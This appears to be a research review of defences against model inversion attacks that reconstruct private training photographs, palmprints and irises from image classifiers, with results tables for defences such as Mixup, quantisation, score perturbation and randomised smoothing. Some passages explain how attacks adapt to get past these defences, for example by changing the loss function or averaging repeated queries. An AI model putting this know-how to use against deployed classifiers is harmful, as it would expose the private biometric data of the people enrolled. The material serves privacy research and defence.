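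Returning only labels blocks decoders and score-based searches, but not boundary-based attacks. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran BREP-MI against a FaceNet64 classifier of 1,000 CelebA identities that returned only labels. The attack succeeded on 73 of the 100 people they targeted, and LOKT's published success rates on similar classifiers are higher.

Returning only a label also makes the classifier less useful to honest users. A face-recognition system often uses the top score to decide that a visitor is not enrolled, which it can't do from the label alone.

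### Small changes that spoil a decoder

A provider can keep publishing full score vectors but alter them slightly. Zhou and colleagues choose the changes so that a decoder trained on the altered scores should get worse at reconstructing the private photographs. The defender first trains its own decoder as a stand-in for the attacker's. It then compares two gradients, one from training on the altered scores and one that would increase the error on private photographs, and adjusts the scores until the gradients point in nearly the same direction. The adjustments must not change which class has the highest score.

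The defence reduced the share of reconstructions classified as the right person from 32.32% to 5.08% in a test on a classifier of 100 FaceScrub identities, with a decoder trained on photographs of 100 other people. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 94.82%, and the average score vector moved by a distance of only 0.0034. The effect of such a small change is consistent with the earlier finding that decoders rely on very low scores.

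The protection was weaker on other data. Attack accuracy fell from 94.80% to 74.72% on handwritten digits and from 46.10% to 38.64% on CIFAR-10. The defence also depends on the defender guessing which decoder the attacker will use. On FaceScrub, the defender's stand-in decoder had five layers, and an attacker using six layers still reached 20.46% accuracy, compared with 33.67% without the defence. Two simple countermeasures, adding random noise to the scores and passing them through the softmax function again, made the attacker's results worse.

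Zhou and colleagues tested only decoder attacks. The defence can't affect a label-only attack, which would receive the same answers as before. It would probably have little effect on a score-based search, except perhaps at the very start, because the scores of the candidates being compared usually differ by far more than 0.0034.

### What temperature can and can't hide

With temperature T, the classifier turns the logit oᵢ of class i into the score

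sᵢ = exp(oᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ / T).

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the label stays the same. The logarithm of the ratio between two scores is

ln(sᵢ / sⱼ) = (oᵢ − oⱼ) / T.

Temperature therefore scales every log ratio by the same factor. For face 1, the log ratio between Anna and Beth is 0.85 at temperature 1 and 0.42 at temperature 2. If the scores are exact, a search that ranks faces by the log ratio between Anna and the highest-scoring other person gets the same order at every temperature. Sharpening destroys information only when the service also rounds the scores, as in the table above, or when they become too extreme for the computer to store.

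Attacks with a fixed objective can still go wrong. For example, an attack that tries to raise a score to 1 can barely improve on 0.9998, even if the face looks wrong.

### Defences that make the classifier too sure of itself

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that three published defences have this effect, though their designers had different aims. BiDO trains the classifier so that its internal features depend less on the input image and more on the label. MIDRE erases random patches of the training photographs. Negative label smoothing pushes the classifier to be more certain than ordinary training does.

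All three classifiers gave high scores to photographs of people outside the training set, which Zhang and colleagues call false certainty. The table covers ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub, and its second column gives the average top score for these photographs. The attack is PPA, which uses the classifier's weights.

| Training | Top score for strangers | Accuracy on real photographs (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
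|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.42 | 96.39 | 85.93 |
| BiDO | 0.60 | 92.54 | 49.40 |
| MIDRE | 0.88 | 90.60 | 23.33 |
| Negative label smoothing | 0.90 | 92.21 | 16.00 |
| BiDO+ | 0.22 | 93.21 | 52.39 |
| Input Mixup | 0.27 | 94.64 | 10.93 |

A generator attack starts from a random face. Against the undefended classifier, Anna's score is high only near faces that look like her, so a rising score usually means progress. Against the three defended classifiers, her score is also high across broad regions of unrelated faces. The search enters one of these regions, the score reaches nearly 1, and the gradient fades. Zhang and colleagues, who call this premature saturation, tracked the attack step by step and found that the distance to the nearest real photograph had barely fallen by that point.

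Changing the temperature T tests the explanation, because it changes how certain a classifier looks without changing its weights or labels. Softening a defended classifier by raising T from 4 to 35 lowered its average top score for strangers from 0.90 to 0.37 and raised attack accuracy from 29% to 84%, although the paper's introduction gives the starting accuracy as 24%. Sharpening an undefended classifier raised its average top score for strangers from 0.38 to 0.94 and lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

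These results are strong because nothing about the learned faces changed. The defended classifier still held enough information for an 84% success rate, but the attack had been failing to use it. Overconfidence about strangers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the sharpened classifier was at least as overconfident as the defended one, and the attack still succeeded nearly twice as often against it. BiDO+ adds photographs of strangers to BiDO's training to correct this overconfidence, but attack accuracy rose by only three points, so most of BiDO's protection comes from something else.

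False certainty also makes the classifier worse at rejecting strangers, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose a door camera uses a score threshold that accepts 95% of photographs of known people. It would also accept 19% of strangers with the undefended classifier and 98% with negative label smoothing, which would make the threshold useless.

All of these attacks used the classifier's gradients, so the following claims about query-only attacks are inferences. RLB-MI and MIRROR also start from strangers' faces and search for a high target score, so false certainty should mislead them in much the same way. Using log ratios could partly avoid this, but only if the service returned enough digits. BREP-MI doesn't receive scores, so a saturated score can't stop it. However, the defences retrain the classifier, which may also move its boundaries. Changing the temperature can't test the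 effect of that, because it leaves the boundaries where they are.

### Blending the training photographs

Input Mixup, an ordinary training technique, gave the lowest attack accuracy in the table without false certainty. It trains the classifier on blends of two photographs and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

For a picture that is 70% Anna and 30% Beth, the correct answer is 0.7 for Anna and 0.3 for Beth. The mixing proportion λ is drawn at random for each pair, and a parameter α controls whether the blends tend to be even or lopsided.

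With α at 2.5, Mixup cut PPA's attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 85.93% to 10.93%, while the classifier's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On CelebA, attack accuracy fell from 73.26% to 19.01% and classifier accuracy from 91.78% to 87.67%. Mixup did best in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, network and attack that Zhang and colleagues tried.

The blended images must contribute to Mixup's effect, because softer labels alone don't explain it. Ordinary label smoothing also trains on softened labels, but with unblended photographs, and the attack reached 86.27% against it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Mixup weakens the gradients that lead towards one person. These tests, too, used only attacks with access to the classifier's weights, so they don't show whether Mixup would slow an attack that uses only the classifier's scores or labels.

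### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A defence that works by stalling one particular attack may fail against a different one. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested this with two small changes to PPA. They made its initial steps ten times larger and replaced its loss function with either cross-entropy or negatively smoothed cross-entropy.

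The smoothed loss directly addresses saturation. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the target's logit is s − 1, where s is the target's score, so it vanishes as s approaches 1. The smoothed loss uses a label of about 1.05 instead of 1, which makes the slope roughly s − 1.05. Since no score can exceed 1, this slope never vanishes. At a score of 0.999, it is about fifty times as steep as the ordinary one.

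The table shows attack accuracy against ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub, first for standard PPA and then for the most successful of the three versions. Trap-MID is a defence that adds a hidden pattern for each person to steer the attack away from the real face.

| Training | Accuracy on real photographs (%) | Standard attack (%) | Best version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.3 | 82.3 | 96.9 |
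| BiDO | 92.0 | 75.4 | 87.6 |
| MIDRE | 94.1 | 45.6 | 70.4 |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1 | 10.5 | 69.2 |
| Trap-MID | 92.6 | 40.1 | 87.3 |
| Mixup | 97.1 | 48.8 | 90.6 |

Negative label smoothing lost most of its apparent protection, as expected if it mainly works by saturating the score. Smith and colleagues also judged the same images with a second evaluator, trained to ignore very faint patterns, and success against negative label smoothing still rose from 6.9% to 47.6%, so a more permissive evaluator doesn't explain the change. On CelebA, though, the best version raised success against this defence only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

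The Mixup result doesn't directly contradict that of Zhang and colleagues. Smith and colleagues set α to 0.4, which usually leaves one photograph dominant, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 2.5, which produces more even blends. Even the standard attack reached 48.8% against the 0.4 version, compared with 10.93% against the stronger 2.5 version. The stronger version needs the same adaptive test before anyone relies on it.

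Smith and colleagues also used the classifier's gradients throughout. A comparable test of score-based searches would change the reward, for example by using log ratios instead of scores. A test of boundary-based attacks might vary the size of the sphere or submit the same image several times.

### Storing the classifier at lower precision

Quantisation stores a network's weights and internal values with fewer bits, usually to save memory. This changes the computation inside the network, and Liu and Zhu point out that the new scores could reveal either less or more about an image than the old ones. Rounded scores, by contrast, can't contain more information about the image than the exact scores they are computed from.

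Quantisation can also block an attack's gradients while leaving the classifier's answers exposed. When Liu and Zhu ran PLG-MI against 8-bit palmprint classifiers, the attack received no usable gradient. RLB-MI, which they call RL-MIA, still recovered 40% of the palms from an 8-bit classifier by using the classifier's scores.

The table gives strict success for a score-based attack and a label-only attack. "Refined" means Liu and Zhu adjusted how the network rounds its values, to restore accuracy while discouraging the classes from moving further apart.

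| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | RL-MIA, scores (%) | BREP-MI, labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmprints, full precision | 99.01 | 54 | 20 |
| Palmprints, 8-bit | 98.03 | 40 | 30 |
| Palmprints, 6-bit | 98.03 | 28 | 18 |
| Palmprints, 4-bit | 60.10 | 32 | 20 |
| Palmprints, 4-bit refined | 96.55 | 26 | 12 |
| Irises, full precision | 95.20 | 90.67 | 66 |
| Irises, 4-bit refined | 92.67 | 86.67 | 62.67 |
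| Irises, 3.5-bit refined | 82.53 | 76.67 | 48.67 |

On palmprints, the refined 4-bit classifier halved RL-MIA's success and lost 2.5 points of accuracy. That is a useful trade, but the attack still recovered 13 palms, down from 27. Each person accounts for two percentage points of the success rate, and a breakdown of the same model elsewhere in the paper gives 24% and 10% instead of 26% and 12%. Liu and Zhu also chose the refined models by their test accuracy, so the accuracy figures may be slightly too high.

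Lowering a classifier's precision does not by itself give dependable protection against these attacks. On palmprints, RL-MIA succeeded on seven fewer people after the move to 8 bits, and BREP-MI on five more. Both attacks did worse against the 6-bit classifier than the 8-bit one, though the two had the same accuracy. On irises, attack success fell clearly only when the classifier lost a lot of accuracy. On faces, two refined 3.5-bit classifiers had accuracies of about 71% and 72%, and RL-MIA reached 52.26% on one and 60.38% on the other, compared with 57.92% at full precision.

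### Changing scores most where the classifier is unsure

Liu and Zhu also tested Stealthy Shield Defense (SSD), which alters the scores after the classifier computes them and needs no retraining. SSD can change a score vector by a total of at most ε × H, where ε is a setting and H is the vector's entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread. This limit keeps confident answers almost the same while allowing large changes to uncertain ones.

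Two invented score vectors show the effect when ε is 0.1. If Anna scores 0.98 and the others score 0.005 each, the entropy is 0.13, so SSD may move the scores by 0.013 in total. For (0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.07, 0.03), the entropy is 1.31 and the limit is 0.13. To change the label, the total movement must be at least as large as the gap between the top two scores, which is 0.975 in the first vector and 0.05 in the second. SSD can therefore change only the second label. Unlike rounding or temperature, this lets it affect label-only attacks, but it also gives honest users some wrong answers.

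On irises, SSD's effect depended on the classifier. At full precision, SSD barely changed BREP-MI's strict success rate (66% to 65.33%) but lowered RL-MIA's from 90.67% to 82.67%, and classifier accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94%. The effect was much larger on a refined 4.5-bit classifier trained with ordinary label smoothing, where BREP-MI's success rate fell from 63.33% to 37.33% and accuracy from 92.8% to 87.6%. On a similar 4-bit classifier, BREP-MI's success rate fell from 66% to 33.33%, LOKT's from 8.67% to zero, and accuracy from 92.67% to 86.27%.

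Label smoothing raises the entropy of the classifier's output and narrows the gap between its top scores. With ε at 0.1, SSD would change about 5% of labels on the two smoothed classifiers and 0.26% on the full-precision one.

Random label errors should mostly increase the number of queries BREP-MI needs. The attack enlarges its sphere only when all 32 points get the target label. With a 5% error rate, 32 correct labels would all be returned unchanged only 19% of the time if the errors were independent, but the attack can try up to 1,000 times at each radius. When Jin and colleagues tested BREP-MI on faces with 5% of labels replaced at random, it succeeded on 71% of targets, down from 73%. SSD's errors probably do more harm because they occur on images with close top scores, which are more common near the boundary, where BREP-MI gets its directions.

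SSD lowered BREP-MI's success rate on all seven classifiers that Liu and Zhu compared, but its effect on RL-MIA was inconsistent. On a 4-bit classifier refined with slightly negative label smoothing, RL-MIA's success rate rose from 81.33% to 88%, or from 122 irises to 132. Some of that increase may be chance, since RL-MIA's search is random. But it makes sense that SSD reduces a score-based search's success less, because a slightly altered score is still useful when the label is wrong.

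These tests cover both attack families, but neither attack was adapted to SSD. If SSD picks new random changes for each query, an attacker could submit the same image several times and average the answers.

### Voting over noisy copies

Jin and colleagues aim to hide label changes as well as scores. The service makes multiple copies of each submitted image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns only the most common label. This technique, randomised smoothing, comes from research on adversarial examples, where it can guarantee that small changes to an image will not alter the answer.

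The guarantee covers every image within a distance R of the submitted one:

R = (σ / 2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the noise strength, p_A is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote, and p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a point on the bell curve. If the guarantee fails with probability at most α (here an error rate, not the Mixup setting), someone who sees the label can tell the image from a chosen neighbour with probability at most 0.5 + α/2.

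The test used BREP-MI against the FaceNet64 described above. Accuracy comes from 1,000 photographs, one per person, and each vote used 100 copies.

| Noise strength σ | Attack success (%) | Classifier accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 44 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 98.4 |
| 0.06 | 17 | 95.0 |
| 0.08 | 8 | 81.6 |

At σ = 0.1, attack success fell to 4%, and accuracy fell further. The best balance is around σ = 0.05, where the defence prevents most of the recoveries and lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. The undefended classifier got all 1,000 photographs right, so they may be easier than new ones, and the defence could lower accuracy more on new photographs. The defence also needs 100 classifications for each answer instead of one.

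Jin and colleagues compared this with DP-SGD, which adds noise during training to limit what the classifier learns from any one photograph. DP-SGD lowered the attack's success rate to 17%, but only by reducing the classifier's accuracy to 61.7%.

The guarantee probably isn't what stops BREP-MI. Even if all 100 copies agree, the lower limit on p_A at 99% confidence is only about 0.955, which gives a radius of at most 0.17 when σ is 0.1. Spread over the 12,288 values of a 64 × 64 colour image, scaled from 0 to 1, that radius is less than half a brightness level per value. BREP-MI's steps in the generator's latent space move the image much further. The service in this test also returned a label without checking whether the guarantee held.

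The drop from 73% to 4% is therefore an experimental result, not a proven bound. It may occur because the noisy vote changes the shape of the classifier's regions, so that moving away from the new boundaries no longer leads towards the right face. With noise added, the classifier may also assign some people's names to random faces less often, which would leave BREP-MI without a starting image for those people.

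The defence was tested for inversion only against this label-only attack. If the service published the vote shares, attackers would have scores again. A substitute-based attack such as LOKT may also be harder to stop. When Jin and colleagues tried to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier from being copied through its labels, the copy got worse largely because the protected classifier did too. They conclude that smoothing hides fine detail around each query but not the classifier's overall behaviour, which LOKT's substitute learns.
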